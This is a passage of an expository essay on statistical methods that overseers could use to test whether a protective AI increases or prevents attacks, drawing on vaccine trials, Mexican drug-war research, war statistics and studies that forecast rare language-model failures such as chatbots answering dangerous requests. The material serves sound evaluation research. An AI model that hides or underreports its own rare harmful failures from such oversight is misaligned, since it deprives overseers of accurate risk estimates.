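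Cases in Sierra Leone fell so quickly that, according to *Comparative ethnographies of medical research*, testing whether the vaccines prevented disease became impossible in most situations, and the trials there measured immune responses instead. A trial in neighbouring Guinea succeeded by recruiting around new cases. Each time doctors confirmed one, the researchers listed the people connected to the patient and randomized that group, or "ring", as a cluster. *Efficacy and effectiveness of an rVSV-vectored vaccine in preventing Ebola virus disease*, the trial's final report, explains that this kept the study in pockets of high incidence while the epidemic declined. According to *Simulations for designing and interpreting intervention trials in infectious diseases*, a trial that allocated the vaccine at random across the population would have had too little statistical power to reach a conclusion.

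Overseers could copy the ring design by waiting for a serious attack and then drawing lots to decide which of the organizations likely to be hit next, such as other power companies with the same software, would go unprotected. They would learn far more from each unprotected month than they would in regions where nothing was happening. But they would also be withholding protection from people known to be in danger.

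## What can be learned without ordering protection off?

In the trials described so far, the overseers would order protection off in regions that might want to keep it. In an encouragement design, they would randomize only an incentive to decline protection, and each region would decide for itself. For example, the overseers might choose 100 of the 200 regions by lot and offer each money for its schools if it declines some of the AI's interventions for a year. They would then compare attacks in all 100 regions that got the offer with attacks in the 100 that didn't, regardless of what each region decided.

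*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) traces the method to papers from 1979 and 1984. The method suits cases where withholding would be hard to justify, such as flu vaccination. Studies had already shown that the vaccine helped some groups, so researchers were reluctant to withhold it. Researchers at one American clinic instead randomly chose which doctors would receive reminders about eligible patients. *Assessing the effect of an influenza vaccine in an encouragement design* (Hirano, Imbens and colleagues, 2000) reanalysed the results for 2,893 patients in 1980. Among patients whose doctors received reminders, 30.7% had the vaccine and 7.8% went to hospital with respiratory problems that winter, compared with 19.0% and 9.2% of the other patients.

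### From the offer to the effect of protection

The overseers can't simply compare regions that gave up protection with regions that kept it. In the flu trial, 34% of the vaccinated patients had chronic lung disease, compared with 26% of the unvaccinated, so the vaccinated patients were in more danger to begin with. Because 8.4% of them went to hospital, compared with 8.5% of the unvaccinated, a simple comparison would make the vaccine look useless even if it helped. Similarly, the regions that feel safest would probably be the most willing to give up an AI's protection.

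Suppose 30% of regions would accept the offer, and protection doubles minor attacks there from 6 to 12 a year. The other 70% are more dangerous and would refuse.

| | Share of regions | Attacks per region if offered | Attacks per region if not offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would accept | 30% | 6 (protection off) | 12 (protection on) |
| Would refuse | 70% | 24 (protection on) | 24 (protection on) |
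| Average | | 18.6 | 20.4 |

Among the regions with an offer, those without protection have 18 fewer attacks than those with it, three times the true effect of 6.

The lottery lets the overseers recover the right figure, because it puts about the same share of willing regions in each group. Regions that would refuse keep their protection either way. As EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect* explains, they therefore can't account for any of the difference between the two averages. The whole difference of 1.8 attacks comes from the 30% that accept, so each of them has 1.8/0.3 = 6 fewer attacks. In general:

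effect of going without protection = (A1 − A0) / (W1 − W0)

A1 and A0 are the average numbers of attacks in regions with and without an offer, and W1 and W0 are the shares of those regions that go without protection. Subtracting W0 accounts for regions that would have given up protection without an offer. The result is an instrumental-variable estimate, with the offer as the instrument.

### When the calculation is valid

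*Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables* (Angrist, Imbens and Rubin, 1993; journal version 1996) sets out the assumptions behind this calculation. Two of these assumptions are easy to check. The offers must be random, which the overseers can ensure by drawing lots, and they must change some regions' decisions, which the overseers can see from the number that accept.

There must also be no "defiers", regions that would give up protection without an offer but keep it if they got one. *Instrumental Variable Estimation When Compliance is not Deterministic* (2014) considers this assumption plausible for a lottery that let winners enrol in Medicaid, an American public health insurance programme, since winning gave nobody a reason to avoid insurance. It is less certain here, because a government that was about to drop the AI might take an offer of money as a sign that protection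 was valuable, and keep it. Researchers call this assumption monotonicity too, but it concerns only how regions respond to the offer, so it can hold even if protection sometimes does harm.

If the power companies and hospitals in a region each made their own decision, a weaker version of the assumption might be enough. *Bridging preference-based instrumental variable studies and cluster-randomized encouragement experiments* (2020) assumes only that a stronger inducement never lowers the average take-up in a cluster.

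The most doubtful assumption is that the offer affects attacks only by changing who has protection. Economists call this the exclusion restriction. *Labour by Design* (2022) describes how it could fail in research that uses the draft to study how military service affects earnings. Some men might have left the country to avoid the draft, and their time abroad could have changed their earnings even though they never served.

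It may also have failed in the flu trial. Reminders led to 11.7 more vaccinations and 1.4 fewer hospital patients per 100 people, so the formula implies that every 100 extra vaccinations kept 12 people out of hospital, although only 9.2 in every 100 patients without reminders went to hospital. Hirano and colleagues estimated that the reminders helped patients who would have had the vaccine anyway about as much as those who had it because of the reminder. Perhaps the reminders prompted doctors to take other precautions. The evidence is weak because the difference in hospital visits was not quite statistically significant.

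An offer to give up a protective AI would break the rule if it alerted attackers. Suppose news of the offers brings two extra attacks a year to every region that receives an offer, including those that refuse. The average in those regions rises from 18.6 to 20.6, which is 0.2 higher than the average in the other regions. Dividing that difference by 0.3, the share of regions that accept, would suggest that going without protection adds 0.7 attacks a year, so an AI that had doubled attacks in the willing regions would look slightly useful. The division magnifies any side effect of the offer, especially when few regions accept.

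The payment could have side effects too. Jones argues in *The Economics of Exclusion Restrictions in IV Models* that the assumption is often likely to fail among people whose decision the inducement doesn't change. A region that was going to drop the AI anyway would still collect the money, and could spend it on guards. The overseers could reduce these problems by making the offers privately and paying for something unrelated to security. They could also make offers to a few regions whose laws forbid them to give up the AI. If attacks changed there, the offer itself must be responsible. But finding no change would not settle whether the assumption holds, and *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) says that researchers have to argue for it case by case.

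Finally, one region's decision must not affect attacks in another. Hirano and colleagues admit that this is an undesirably strong assumption for an infectious disease, because a vaccinated person is less likely to infect others. Spillovers between regions would violate this assumption here, and would also distort a trial that orders protection off.

### How many more regions it takes

If 30% of regions respond, the difference between the two groups is only 30% of the effect on those regions. The sample a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the difference it has to detect, so this trial needs 1/0.3², or about 11, times as many observations as it would if every region responded. *Take-up and the Inverse-Square Rule for Power Calculations Revisited*, on the World Bank's Development Impact blog, mentions a financial education experiment in which 0.8% of people took part. By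 the same rule, that experiment needed about 15,600 times the sample it would have needed with full participation.

The running example needs slightly more than 11 times as many regions. Most regions in both groups keep their protection, and if protection doubles attacks, their attack counts are higher and vary more. Detecting a doubling of minor attacks within a year would take about 90 regions in each group instead of 6, which is still possible with 200 regions. Detecting a doubling of serious attacks in 2.35 years would take about 1,400 in each group instead of 104.

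The larger trial would also leave more places unprotected. If 30% of 1,400 regions went without the AI for 2.35 years, the total would be about 1,000 unprotected region-years, compared with about 240 if the overseers had ordered protection off. The ethical advantage is that every unprotected region chose the risk, though this leaves open whether a government can consent on behalf of its residents.

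The trial would lose less precision if regions could tell how the AI affected them. Regions where it provoked the most attacks would then give it up first, and the effect would be larger among them than elsewhere. In an example on the Development Impact blog, cutting participation from 100% to 50% lowers statistical power from 99.7% to 64.7% if people's decisions are unrelated to how much they would gain. If those who would gain most join first, power falls only to 90.4%. With 5% participation, power is very low in either case.

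### Regions that would never accept

*Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects* (Angrist and Imbens, 1995) showed that the estimate applies only to those whose decision the inducement changes. In the table above, the regions that refuse have 24 attacks each with protection, and nobody sees how many they would have without it. The AI might be halving their attacks from 48 or doubling them from 12, and the trial's results would be the same. Regions with nuclear power stations, where the answer matters most, would probably refuse any offer, so the trial would reveal the least about them.

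The overseers could also randomize the size of the offer. If 10% of regions accepted a small payment and 40% accepted a large one, the overseers could see whether the effect changed as more reluctant regions joined. They would still have to guess at the effect in regions that refused even the largest payment.

### When the AI breaks down

Unplanned outages of a protective AI show what happens when protection stops. An outage is a fair test only if its cause is unrelated to the level of danger, as might be true of a cut cable or a failed power supply. If attackers disabled the AI, or a wave of attacks overloaded it, the outage would make the absence of protection look far more dangerous than it is. The overseers should therefore have someone classify the cause of each outage before seeing how many attacks followed. The sensors also need separate power and connections, or attacks during an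 outage will go unrecorded.

Most outages would be too short to reveal much. A region that has 10 minor attacks a year would average 0.007 in six hours. Even if all 200 regions had one six-hour outage each, the overseers would record only one or two attacks. It would take 146,000 such outages to equal one year of observing 100 unprotected regions.

Short outages also bias the results in the AI's favour, as monthly switching did, because attacks it has already provoked keep arriving. An outage can therefore help show how many attacks the AI was stopping, but not how many it was creating.

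### Just above and just below the line

If the AI protects a region only when its danger score reaches a fixed level, researchers can compare regions just above and just below that level. Suppose the level is 50 out of 100. Regions that score 49 and 51 are almost equally dangerous, but only those at 51 are protected. If regions just above 50 have markedly more attacks than regions just below it, protection is probably responsible. Researchers call this a regression discontinuity design.

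The comparison fails if anyone can push a region across the cut-off, or if something else also changes at that score. Attackers who knew the rule might keep their activity just low enough for a region to score 49. The overseers can check for this by counting the regions on each side, since an unusually large number just below 50 would suggest manipulation. They would also need to make sure that no police force or insurer used the same cut-off.

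Precision is also a serious problem here. If the 200 regions' scores were spread evenly, only eight would be within two points of the line. A wider band would include more regions, but they would be less alike. Dell and Querubin had about 12,000 hamlets for their study of bombing in Vietnam. They needed that many because the score was only one influence on the planners. Being just below a rounding point raised the share of months with strikes by 5.4 percentage points, against an average of 28%. They therefore used the rounding as an instrument, like a random offer, and divided the difference in outcomes by the rounding's effect on bombing.

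Their estimate covers only places where the score affected the decision to bomb. Planners with detailed intelligence about a valuable target would have bombed it whatever its score. Similarly, comparing regions that score around 50 can't show what protection does in a region that scores 95.

### Close elections and the Mexican drug war

An election can create the same kind of dividing line. In December 2006, Mexico's new president, Felipe Calderón of the National Action Party (PAN), began sending troops and federal police against drug traffickers. *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War* (Dell, 2015) examines whether these crackdowns increased violence. Simply comparing places with and without crackdowns would not have answered this, because the authorities might have cracked down where they expected violence to rise anyway.

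Mayors in Mexico appoint the local police chief, and those from the PAN were more likely to ask the federal government for help. Dell therefore compared towns where the PAN narrowly won the mayor's office with towns where it narrowly lost. In 2007 and 2008, the PAN came first in 70 municipalities and second in 82 by a margin of five percentage points or less. The two groups did not differ significantly on any of 25 characteristics, including income, population and voter turnout, and their homicide rates had been similar for 17 years.

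Throughout the new mayors' three-year term, towns where the PAN had barely won had about 33 more drug-related homicides per 100,000 people each year than towns where it had barely lost, with a standard error of 9. The drug-related homicide rate rose to 5.5 times its level in the months before the election where the PAN had barely won, and doubled where it had barely lost. The rate for all homicides rose too, so the difference is unlikely to come from officials labelling killings differently in PAN towns.

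More than 85% of the drug-related violence consisted of traffickers killing one another, and violence increased most in the towns most valuable to them. Dell concludes that crackdowns weakened the gang in control of a town and that rivals then fought to take over the town. A protective AI could create threats in this way without provoking the group it acted against. How likely this is depends on whether attackers compete for exclusive control, as traffickers do for smuggling routes. The Mexican gangs also faced little risk of prosecution, since fewer than 20% of homicides led to an arrest.

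The crackdowns also affected other towns. Dell used a model of the road network to predict where traffickers would go to avoid towns with newly elected PAN mayors. When a predicted route moved into a municipality, the chance of at least one drug-related homicide there in a given month rose from 4.8% to 6.2%, and the value of drugs seized rose by 18%. Dell also cites a study of Buenos Aires in which police guarding Jewish institutions greatly reduced car theft nearby but may have moved some of it two blocks away.

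The figure of 33 is strictly the effect of having a PAN mayor. The security forces would not release local data on their deployments, so Dell could not divide that figure by the difference in crackdowns between PAN and other towns to estimate the effect of a crackdown. She found that important drug arrests, though rare, were about twice as common after narrow PAN victories, and her tests did not support differences in corruption as an explanation. Some towns with other mayors also had crackdowns, which would make 33 an underestimate of a crackdown's effect.

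The towns where the PAN lost were not an undisturbed control group either. García-Ramos (2022), in *The Mexican Drug War*, studied the months between an election and the new mayor taking office. In municipalities near the US border, killings between gangs rose where the Institutional Revolutionary Party, the PAN's main opponent, had won, and fell where the PAN had won. García-Ramos suggests that gangs fought over places where they expected no crackdown. The election result changed their behaviour before any policy changed, as an offer to give up a protective AI might. If the fighting between gangs continued under the new mayors, Dell's comparison would have understated the harm.

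Because this was a natural experiment, nobody had to withhold or impose anything for the research, but researchers had to wait for events to supply the data. Drug violence killed over 50,000 people in Mexico between 2007 and 2012, and Dell's study did not appear until 2015. In the towns that voted in 2007 and 2008, the estimated effect was already 22 extra homicides per 100,000 people in the first year. A trial that introduced the crackdown in randomly chosen towns might have revealed the danger while the government could still change course.

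## How many threat events would a trial need?

A trial with two equal arms has to record about 70 attacks to detect a doubling. This number is the same for minor attacks and catastrophes, so whether a trial can detect a doubling depends on how long it takes for 70 attacks of that kind to happen.

### Where the number comes from

The overseers watch each arm for T region-years and compare the attack rates, r0 without protection and r1 with it. Even if the true rates never change, the number of attacks varies by chance. When attacks are independent of one another, the variance of the count equals its average, so the measured difference between the arms has a standard error (its typical chance variation) of √((r0 + r1)/T). For 80% power at the usual 5% threshold, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors, and squaring this gives the 7.85 in the cluster formula. Solving for T gives:

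region-years per arm = 7.85 × (r0 + r1) / (r1 − r0)²

If protection doubles the rate, this comes to about 23.5/r0.

| Severity of attack | Yearly rate without protection | Region-years per arm | Time with 100 regions per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10 | 2.35 | 9 days |
| Serious | 0.1 | 235 | 2.35 years |
| Catastrophic | 0.001 | 23,500 | 235 years |

A trial of catastrophes would take 235 years. The overseers would replace the AI many times in that period, so the result would apply to a mixture of systems.

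Multiplying the region-years by the two rates gives the number of attacks. r0 cancels out, so the trial records about 24 attacks in the unprotected arm and 47 in the protected arm whatever the value of r0. If protection made no difference, each of those 71 attacks would be equally likely to fall in either arm, and a split more uneven than 44 to 27 would happen less than 5% of the time. Overseers who wanted this kind of evidence about catastrophes would have to wait for about 71 of them.

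Larger effects need fewer events, and smaller ones need far more. The times below again assume 100 regions in each arm.

| True effect of protection | Events needed | Time for serious attacks | Time for catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times as many | 12 | 39 days | 11 years |
| Twice as many | 71 | 2.35 years | 235 years |
| 20% more | 950 | 43 years | 4,300 years |
| Half as many | 71 | 4.7 years | 470 years |
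| None at all | 8 | 9 months | 78 years |

Even if the AI prevented every catastrophe, the trial in the last row would need 78 years to demonstrate this.

The arms don't have to be the same size. If the overseers withheld protection from only 20 of the 200 regions, detecting a doubling of serious attacks would take about 4.8 years instead of 2.35. But the total time without protection would fall from 235 region-years to 96, because the 180 protected regions would provide plenty of evidence about the attack rate under protection.

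These are minimum figures, because they leave out differences between regions. If the standard deviation of the regions' rates equals their mean (k = 1), the cluster formula gives two weeks instead of nine days, and nearly 400 years instead of 235. The trial would also need more attacks if they came in bursts. If every hostile campaign produced three attacks, it would need about 210, because it would still need 70 separate campaigns.

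### When no catastrophe happens

A trial long enough to test for a doubling of serious attacks would often end without a catastrophe. The chance of seeing none is 62% if protection has no effect on catastrophes and 49% if it doubles them.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) addresses this problem for surgeons who claim to have had no deaths. If a complication has not occurred in n patients, the upper 95% limit on its probability is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. It works because, if the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no events in T region-years is e^(−rT), which falls to 5% when rT is about 3.

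After 100 region-years without a catastrophe, the true rate could therefore be as high as 0.03 a year, 30 times the rate assumed in the running example. Lowering that limit to the assumed rate of 0.001 would take 3,000 region-years without a catastrophe, or 15 years with all 200 regions. If the true rate were 0.001, the chance of no catastrophe in those 15 years would be only 5%.

The rule of three is also a poor way to compare two arms. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that decision makers who use it to compare interventions may mix methods and reach incoherent conclusions. If there were one catastrophe in 1,000 unprotected region-years and none in 1,000 protected ones, the ordinary estimate for the unprotected arm would be 0.001, but the rule would give 0.003 for the protected arm. Someone who compared these figures would conclude that protection might triple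 the danger, even though the only catastrophe happened without it.

### A test that randomizes predictions

The closest published method to randomized withholding also needs many cases. It comes from *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) and tests whether predictions change the outcomes they predict. For example, a bank that charges risky borrowers higher interest may make them more likely to default.

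In their algorithm, a computer picks one of two predictions at random for each case, with equal probability and without using the evidence. The researchers then record the outcome in the tally for that prediction. After the last case, they compare the two tallies with a chi-squared test and conclude that predictions affect outcomes if the p-value is 0.05 or less.

In simulations, this method usually detected an effect more consistently than an earlier one, using a tenth of the data. The earlier method checks whether a model's accuracy changes after people start using the model. Gower-Winter and Krempl had to rebuild that method from a written description, so the comparison may not be exact.

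The algorithm, applied to a protective AI, would issue false warnings to safe regions as well as suppress true ones. Randomized withholding only suppresses true warnings, so it can't show what a false alarm does in a region where the AI would never have raised one, but it also doesn't frighten anyone without cause.

Gower-Winter and Krempl estimate the number of cases needed for each prediction as:

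N = 3.84 × [2(a0 + a1) − (a0 + a1)²] / [2(a0 − a1)²]

Here a0 and a1 are the shares of cases that turn out badly after each prediction. If 10% of regions suffer a serious attack after a "safe" forecast and 20% after a "danger" forecast, N is 98.

A trial of that size would have about an even chance of detecting the effect, because the formula gives the N at which an average result lands exactly on the threshold for significance, and real results fall above and below the average about equally often. An 80% chance requires replacing 3.84 with 7.85, which raises N to 200. For rare outcomes, the squared term in the numerator has little effect, and dropping it turns the formula with 7.85 into the one for comparing rates.

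They also describe "regions of indistinguishability", the combinations of the shares a0 and a1 that a given number of cases is too small to tell apart. In their simulations, ten cases per prediction were enough when the shares were very different, but 10,000 were too few when they were almost equal. The same idea can be used to state what a trial of a protective AI would leave open. For a trial with 100 regions per arm lasting 2.35 years, the rate formula implies that the overseers could reliably detect an increase in catastrophes only if protection made catastrophes about 36 times as common. Smaller increases would usually look the same as no effect.

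Gower-Winter and Krempl used real data from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion website that had placed some of its recommended items at random. They treated an item's position, left or right, as the "prediction" and a click as the outcome. In the full data, position affected clicks on men's clothes (p = 0.014) but not detectably on women's (p = 0.87). They then drew 1,000 samples at each of several smaller sizes from the men's data to see how often the method would find the effect.

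| Sample size | Share of samples in which the method found the effect |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 9% |
| 100,000 | 52% |

The effect was tiny and clicks were rare. When the researchers discarded most of the records without a click, so that about half of those left had one, they found the effect 23% of the time with a sample of 1,000, instead of 5%. This fits the rule that the number of events matters more than the number of records. But discarding records without events can't help overseers who have too few catastrophes, because it doesn't add any.

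A shopping site can collect 100,000 page views quickly, whereas 200 regions supply only 200 region-years of data each year. Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest that when a predictive model's effects are subtle and experiments are costly or unethical, it may be wrong to use the model at all unless some other method can detect those effects. That is a reasonable default for a lending model, but it is harder to apply to a protective AI because leaving the AI off could also be catastrophic.

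### How long a peace has to last

If people instead switched on a protective AI everywhere and judged it by whether the following decades were peaceful, the history of war suggests they would wait a very long time for an answer. Relatively few large wars between states have occurred since 1945. Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, calculated that this "long peace" would have to continue for another 100 to 140 years before the record of wars alone could establish that it is the lasting change many scholars take it to be.

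A later chapter, *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019), explains the method using 95 wars from 1823 to 2003. It counts a war as large if it killed at least 26,625 people in battle, the threshold for the top quarter. There were 19 large wars up to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years. To see whether chance could explain the drop, Clauset simulated histories that kept each war's start date but drew its size at random from the whole record, so the chance of a war being large never changed. About 62% of these histories contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940.

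The rate of large wars roughly halved. By the rate formula, detecting a halving takes about 70 events, but the record contains only 24. Clauset concludes that any change can't have been dramatic, not that there was none. If the risk has stayed constant, the chance of another war as deadly as the Second World War within 100 years is 43%.

A run of frequent wars would be almost as hard to interpret. Ten large wars began from 1914 to 1939, and about 11% of the simulated histories had a period at least that violent. If a similar run followed the introduction of a protective AI, chance could still plausibly explain it.

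Clauset told Nautilus that a more sophisticated model, with information such as where wars were fought and by whom, could produce an answer somewhat sooner. Even then, the overseers would have only a before-and-after comparison, with all its weaknesses.

### Precursor events

The most obvious way to avoid waiting for catastrophes is to count precursor events. In the running example, one minor attack in 100 is matched by a serious one, and one serious attack in 100 by a catastrophe. If each catastrophe begins as a minor attack that escalates, then:

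catastrophes per year = minor attacks per year × chance that one becomes a catastrophe

The overseers could measure a doubling of the first factor in nine days, but they would still have to assume that protection doesn't change the second.

| Effect on minor attacks | Effect on the chance of escalation | Effect on catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles them | None | Doubles them |
| Doubles them | Cuts it to a quarter | Halves them |
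| Halves them | Multiplies it by four | Doubles them |

The third row could describe an AI that stops amateurs but provokes a hostile government into preparing a much larger threat. Similarly, the drugs in the heart-drug trial suppressed the warning sign but raised the death rate.

Counting serious attacks as well would help, because after 2.35 years the overseers could check whether they had risen or fallen along with minor ones. If not, minor attacks would already have failed as a precursor. If so, the overseers would have some reason to trust the last step, from serious attacks to catastrophes, though it would remain untested.

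Precursors can help estimate the risk of rare nuclear accidents. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts only three to five accidents that damaged a reactor core in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years. That is too few for a sound estimate, so the paper adds smaller accidents and incidents and analyzes the whole range of losses. The results suggest that events costing over a billion dollars are about 100 times as frequent as official safety analyses imply.

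However, a decline in smaller nuclear accidents did not rule out a very large one. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) examined 174 nuclear accidents since 1946. The rate of accidents costing more than $20 million had fallen per reactor since the 1970s, yet the 2011 Fukushima disaster alone accounted for nearly 60% of the damage from all 174. Anyone using the accident rate to track total harm would have been reassured for decades.

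Precursors are therefore better evidence of danger than of safety. If minor and serious attacks both double under protection, the overseers have good reason to worry about catastrophes.

### Extrapolating from the worst attacks so far

As well as counting attacks, the overseers could measure how severe each one was and use the pattern to estimate how often worse attacks would happen, without waiting for one. If one attack in 10 cuts off power to at least 1,000 people, one in 100 to at least 10,000, and one in 1,000 to at least 100,000, then perhaps one in 10,000 would cut off power to at least a million.

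*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) used this idea to predict failures too rare to appear in testing. A chatbot might refuse a dangerous request almost every time but answer it once in 10,000 attempts. The researchers therefore estimated the probability p that the model would misbehave on each request in a test set. They converted each probability to a score, −log(−log p), and plotted the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of requests that scored at least as high. These points tend to lie near a straight line, which can be extended to estimate the highest p in a much larger set of requests.

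When 900 requests were used to predict the worst of 90,000, the forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes tested for the same kind of forecast, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

An error of up to a factor of ten is too large for a trial meant to detect a doubling, though it may be acceptable to a company deciding whether a chatbot needs more safety work. The overseers would have to extrapolate separately for each arm, and an error in either forecast could produce or hide a twofold difference. They wouldn't have to extrapolate as far as Jones and colleagues did, because a 2.35-year trial would record thousands of minor attacks and a catastrophe corresponds to one in 10,000. But they would see only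 one outcome for each attack and couldn't replay it hundreds of times to measure how likely it was to end in disaster.

The method also assumes that the worst events follow the same pattern as less severe ones. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* how this assumption can fail. Suppose one request in a hundred million makes a chatbot likely to comply when it should refuse. A test of a million requests would probably include none of these, but ten billion requests from the public would include about a hundred. A line drawn through the test results would describe only the ordinary requests. Schwarzer and Niekum tested 11 language models on real requests marked as toxic, and the forecasts underestimated the worst case for all 11.

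They solved this by retraining the models so that the worst failures did follow the line. In two artificial settings, a password game and a maze with traps, this reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of 14 to 60. Overseers could try something similar with a protective AI's own mistakes, but a test for threat creation measures the reactions of attackers, whom overseers can't retrain. Jones and colleagues likewise studied only adversaries who don't adapt, and only cases where requests were of the same kind in testing and in use.

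Physical disasters can also break the pattern. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) concludes that the largest nuclear accidents are "dragon kings", events too extreme to belong to the same distribution as the rest. It suggests that a release of radiation becomes a runaway disaster once it passes some threshold. Power grids might behave similarly if the loss of one control centre overloaded the next. In the example above, the attack expected to cut off a million people might then cut off fifty million.

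Researchers studying a language model have another option, because they can run it as often as they like. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes using importance sampling, which involves making an unsafe version of a model that produces harmful answers more often, then weighting each answer by how likely the original model is to give it relative to the unsafe version. If the unsafe version gives an answer 1,000 times as often, each instance counts as a thousandth of an instance. This could estimate how often a protective AI would take some reckless action in a simulation, but not how often a real government would retaliate, because nobody knows the probabilities needed for the weights. Searching for the worst inputs is easier, but as *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out, this shows how a model fails but not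 how likely the failure is.

The overseers could at least check whether new kinds of attack were still appearing. A classical way to estimate the chance that the next attack will be of an unseen kind is to divide the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of attacks. If 2,000 attacks included four kinds that occurred only once, the chance would be about 0.2%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper limit on this chance for failures of AI systems. The limit remains valid when testers check it repeatedly and use it to decide whether to stop. A low figure would make extrapolation more credible. But 0.2% of attacks is still 20 times the share that corresponds to catastrophes, so all the catastrophes could come from kinds of attack that nobody had yet seen.

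### Updating beliefs without waiting for significance

Overseers may have to decide long before they have 70 events. Bayesian updating lets them use whatever evidence they have. They start with a prior probability that protection doubles the rate of catastrophe, then revise it according to how much more or less likely the results are if it does than if it doesn't.

Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that protection doubles the rate from 0.001 to 0.002 and an 80% chance that it has no effect. They then run the 2.35-year trial with 100 regions in each arm.

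| Catastrophes during the trial | Probability of doubling afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| One, in an unprotected region | 16% |
| One, in a protected region | 28% |
| Two, both in protected regions | 44% |

Even after two catastrophes under protection, the overseers would think a doubling was slightly less likely than not. That probability could still justify switching the AI off if they thought its benefits were small. A significance test would not give them a probability to use in that decision.

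The method is weak because, with so little evidence, the answer mostly reflects the prior. A sceptic who began at 50% would end a trial without catastrophes at 44%, and an enthusiast who began at 1% would end at 0.8%, so they would disagree almost as much as before despite having the same data.

The calculation also treats the unprotected rate as known. Under that assumption, 15 years without a catastrophe in 200 protected regions would cut the probability of doubling from 20% to about 1%. But if the overseers were unsure whether the unprotected rate was 0.001 or 0.0001, the lack of catastrophes might only mean that they were rarer than the overseers had thought, with or without the AI.

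Bayesian updating can also include precursors. If minor attacks double, the overseers can raise their estimate for catastrophes by an amount that depends on how closely they believe the two are linked. The method makes them state that belief openly but can't supply evidence for it.

### Pooling different catastrophes

Another way to reach 70 events sooner is to count several kinds of catastrophe together. If the regions faced ten independent kinds, each with a rate of 0.001, the combined rate would be 0.01. Detecting a doubling of all ten rates would then take about 24 years instead of 235.

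Combining the ten kinds of threat works only if protection affects them all in a similar way. If protection doubled five kinds and had no effect on the other five, the combined rate would rise by half, and detecting the rise would take 78 years. If it doubled five and eliminated the other five, the combined rate wouldn't change, however long the trial lasted.

Pooling several protective AIs has the same drawback. Ten countries with separate systems would supply events faster, but the pooled result could hide one aggressive AI that creates threats among nine cautious ones that prevent them. The overseers could estimate a separate effect for each AI and pull the estimates towards their average. With only a few catastrophes per system, though, the estimates would stay close to the average and the aggressive AI would be hard to pick out.

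Comparing total damage instead of the number of events would give a national blackout more weight than a local one, but a few huge events can dominate the total, as Fukushima did. In Clauset's model, war sizes vary so much that their theoretical average is infinite, so the average in any real record can jump whenever a larger war occurs. A comparison of total damage could likewise depend on which arm happened to contain the worst attack.

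### Catastrophes that leave no record

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that historical records understate the risk of catastrophes that could kill everyone, because nobody would be left to count the ones that did. The error is larger when survival is less likely. In their example, a global catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 such worlds, 500 would have no catastrophe, 50 would survive one and 450 would have no people left. Only 50 of the 550 inhabited worlds, or 9%, would have a catastrophe in their records, so historians there would underestimate the risk by a factor of 5.5.

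They were thinking mainly of natural disasters. Nobody could ever discover that an asteroid 100 kilometres wide had hit the Earth in the last million years, because nobody would be here to look for the crater. They concluded that the absence of such a crater doesn't show that these impacts are extremely unlikely.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues against the claim that this biases estimates of risk. One argument against the claim is that survival is itself evidence of safety. People with a quiet history live in 500 of the 1,000 dangerous worlds, but in all of 1,000 perfectly safe ones, so a quiet history favours safety by two to one, just as it would for an outside observer. Those who take their own survival for granted count only worlds with survivors. They compare 500 out of 550 dangerous worlds with 1,000 out of 1,000 safe ones, and get only 1.1 to one. The disagreement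 is largely about which comparison is right.

Overseers who start a trial have good reason to use the first comparison, because they know beforehand that they might not survive the trial. The rule of three would then need no correction. A more ordinary selection problem arises when someone compiles the records afterwards. A survey of protective AIs still in operation would leave out any whose operators had been destroyed along with their records. Registering every AI and every region before the trial, and keeping copies of the data elsewhere, would prevent this for local catastrophes but not for a global one, since no copy would be out of its reach.

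## Can equipoise justify withholding protection?

Researchers who withhold a treatment usually justify this by equipoise, meaning real disagreement or uncertainty among informed experts about which arm of a trial is better. If experts disagree about whether a region is safer with a protective AI or without it, overseers who assign protection by lottery aren't knowingly giving any region the worse option. This could justify withholding protection against minor attacks, but it can't justify a trial designed to count catastrophes, which would take centuries to produce an answer, too late to settle the disagreement. Even where equipoise exists, the overseers need permission from the people they would expose, which a regional government may not be able to give on everyone's behalf.

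### Why doctors may draw lots

A doctor owes each patient the best treatment available. A doctor who thinks treatment B is better than treatment A therefore seems to wrong every patient who is randomly assigned A in a trial. Charles Fried, who introduced the idea of equipoise in 1974, concluded that doctors could enrol patients only if they were themselves uncertain which treatment was better.

Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, argued that hardly any trial could meet this condition. The evidence on the two sides must balance exactly, so a single new result or even a hunch upsets it. Researchers usually propose a trial because early evidence makes a new treatment look promising, so they often favour it before the first patient enrols. In Freedman's view, keeping the interim results from them doesn't help, because doctors have a duty to find out what would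 help their patients, and agreeing to stay ignorant is like failing to ring the laboratory for a test result.

Freedman proposed "clinical equipoise" instead, which depends on the profession and not on the individual doctor. The argument runs as follows:

1. A doctor must give each patient competent care.
2. The profession as a whole decides what counts as competent, on the basis of evidence that its members have presented publicly. People qualify as doctors by mastering this shared knowledge, not by showing that they guess well.
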